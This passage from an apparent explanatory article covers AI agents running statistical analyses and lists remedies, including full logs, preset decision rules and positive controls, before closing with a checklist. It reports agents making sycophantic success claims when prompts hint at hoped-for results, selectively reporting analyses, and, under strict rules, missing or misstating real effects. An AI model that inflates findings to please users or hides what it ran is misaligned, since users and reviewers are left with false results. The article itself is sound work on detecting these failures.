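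These objections suggest that agents should keep a log separate from the main report. The log should contain everything the agent ran, including its mistakes. The report should give the number of analyses and present a few specifications with a reason for each, ideally written before the agent saw the results. Thomas and colleagues point out that choosing which robustness checks to report is another opportunity for selection, but a complete log at least lets readers see what the agent left out.

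### When a remedy hides real effects

A model can avoid inventing effects by never reporting any. Balani and Panda's critical prompt pushed their model toward this, and the model misstated a real effect in 29 of 30 responses. Liu's decision rule also made agents miss real predictors, though the problem was much milder.

The table shows what this trade-off could mean for the 1,000 hypotheses from the earlier example, 100 of which are true. It applies the agents' error rates from Liu's simulation, using the detection rates for the strongest predictor he tested with the rule.

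| Agent | Without the rule: true findings | Without the rule: false findings | With the rule: true findings | With the rule: false findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74 | 306 | 45 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59 | 180 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 71 | 369 | 15 | 9 |

The share of Opus's findings that are false falls from 81% to 38%. Opus also detects fewer of the real predictors, a normal result of demanding stronger evidence. A conventional regression test with about the same false-positive rate would detect roughly 39% of the real predictors, compared with Opus's 45%.

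Sol seems to have become stricter than necessary. It detected 6% of the real predictors, whereas a conventional test with a false-positive rate of 1% would detect about 25%. Sol reported no false findings, but the data are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, it would report 27 false findings alongside its 6 true ones, a worse ratio than without the rule.

An agent that always answers "no" passes a null control, so users also need a positive control, in which they add a known effect to the data and check whether the agent finds it. Rewolinski and colleagues ran a similar test by creating outcomes in which the other variables explained none, 1% or 10% of the variation. As the signal grew, the agent's answers moved in the right direction.

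The best effect to add is the smallest effect of interest. In the large drug trial, an agent that missed an added benefit of 5 points would be too cautious. In the small trial, even a perfect analyst would usually find no significant difference, so the agent should call the result inconclusive.

### A checklist

1. **Ask whether there is an effect before asking why.** Rewriting statements as questions cut the odds of a more sycophantic answer by 62% to 81%.
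2. **Leave hopes and earlier findings out of the request.** Changing one sentence about prior research moved agents' rates of claiming success by 29 to 53 percentage points.
3. **Fix the smallest effect of interest, the specification and the decision rule before looking at outcomes.** A one-sentence rule cut false claims from between 20% and 41% to between 0% and 3%.
4. **If a model labels the data, register the prompt and run it on the next release.** About 73% of false results did not recur.
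5. **Check that the test suits the data.** GPT-5.4 made the right decision on 58% of hard tasks, but also had a close p-value on only 31%.
6. **Repeat the analysis on real and shuffled data, and report every run.** All 11 datasets in one study gave at least one "yes" on the real data, including five that failed both checks.
7. **Keep the code and the full log.** In Luo and colleagues' audit, an AI reviewer that saw only the paper did about as well as chance.
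8. **Add a known effect and see whether the agent finds it.** The rule that eliminated Sol's false claims also eliminated most of its correct ones.
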